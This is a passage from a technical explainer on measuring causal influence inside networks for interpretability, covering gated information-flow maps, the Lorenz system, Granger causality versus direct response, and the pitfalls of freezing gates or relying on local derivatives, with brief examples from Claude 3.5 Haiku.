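With S = 1 and w = 2 as before, the rate is 0.001 at a gate score of −4, 0.41 at 0 and 0.43 at 4, so the influence on the map grows as the target side opens the gate. Freezing the gate at a score of 0 would halve J and reduce the rate from 0.41 to 0.12. If S only feeds a gate and has no influence on the target, J and the rate are both 0 at every state.

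The method assumes that noise reaches every unit and that its variances and covariances change only slowly from state to state. Multiplying all the noise by the same factor leaves the map unchanged, so one can also calculate a map for a system without noise. But the relative amounts of noise matter. In the example, halving the target's noise variance raises the rate from 0.41 to 0.73. For a network that runs without noise, the analyst has to choose these relative amounts.

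Barnett and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. The second variable's rate of change contains the product of the first and third variables, so the first gates the third's influence on the second. By the formula, that influence is zero wherever the first variable is zero. The third variable does not appear in the equation for the first, and the map from the third to the first is zero everywhere.

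They propose applying the maps to transformers and other deep networks but have not yet done so. One obstacle is that their equations do not allow for transmission delays, whereas a transformer passes signals through discrete layers and tokens. They also don't know whether the average of a map over all states equals the transfer entropy when the system is nonlinear.

### Direct response and conditional Granger causality

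The response measure of Cattafesta and colleagues uses the same quantities, except that it takes the source's full variance instead of only the part the other variables cannot predict. Their proof that conditional Granger causality cannot exceed the response assumes that the whole state is recorded. If some variables are missing, the fitted coefficients absorb the missing variables' effects, and Cattafesta and colleagues warn that the Granger measure can then be larger or smaller than the true response.

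Conditioning on a collider gate can make the Granger measure, which is the relative rise in error variance, larger than the true response. In the additive example with β = 1, S has no influence, so the true response is 0. If the analyst conditions on the gate score and has not recorded U, the Granger measure is 0.5. A response computed from the fitted coefficient of −1 would be even higher, at 1.

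Measurement noise can distort a fitted response in the opposite direction. In a simulation of sound waves, Cattafesta and colleagues added noise equal to 30% of the signal's strength, and the standard estimate of the response fell from 124 to 3.9. In an artificial network, we can compute the sensitivity from the weights and avoid both errors.

### Costs of freezing and of local derivatives

Freezing a gate can pair it with source values that never occur with it in the intact network. Suppose T⁺ = G·S with G = σ(S), a common gate in feed-forward networks. At S = 4 the gate is 0.98. If an experimenter freezes it there and sets S to −4, T⁺ becomes −3.93, but the intact network never produces a value below −0.28. Later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training, and their response may be poor evidence about normal operation. Taking the new value of S from another recorded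 step with a similar gate value reduces this risk, but not if the gate is an exact function of S.

Other heads can compensate for a removed signal, so the result depends on how much of the network the experimenter freezes. Suppose removing one head's signal would lower the output by 1, but a later head makes up 0.7 of the loss. The measured effect is 1 if the later head's attention is frozen and 0.3 if it is free to respond. Freezing is appropriate for tracing the connection itself, but predicting how the removal will change the model's output requires leaving the later head free.

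Derivatives can miss the effect of a switch entirely. If T⁺ = γ·G and the gate opens when S + U is above 0, a tiny change in S does not change the gate at almost every step, so the derivative at those steps is 0. Yet changing S from −1 to 1 opens the gate whenever U lies between −1 and 1. For a standard normal U, this is 68% of steps, so the average effect is 0.68γ. Integrated gradients do not solve this for an exact threshold, because the derivative is also 0 almost everywhere along the path. A mixture-of-experts router switches abruptly in the same way when it chooses different experts.

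Luger and colleagues found a boundary of this kind in one head of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model reads a year such as 1776 as "1" followed by "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. Attributions on individual examples suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

Even without a sharp switch, local predictions become less reliable as a change passes through the network. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. When they altered features in the real model, the frozen version predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less accurately many layers later.
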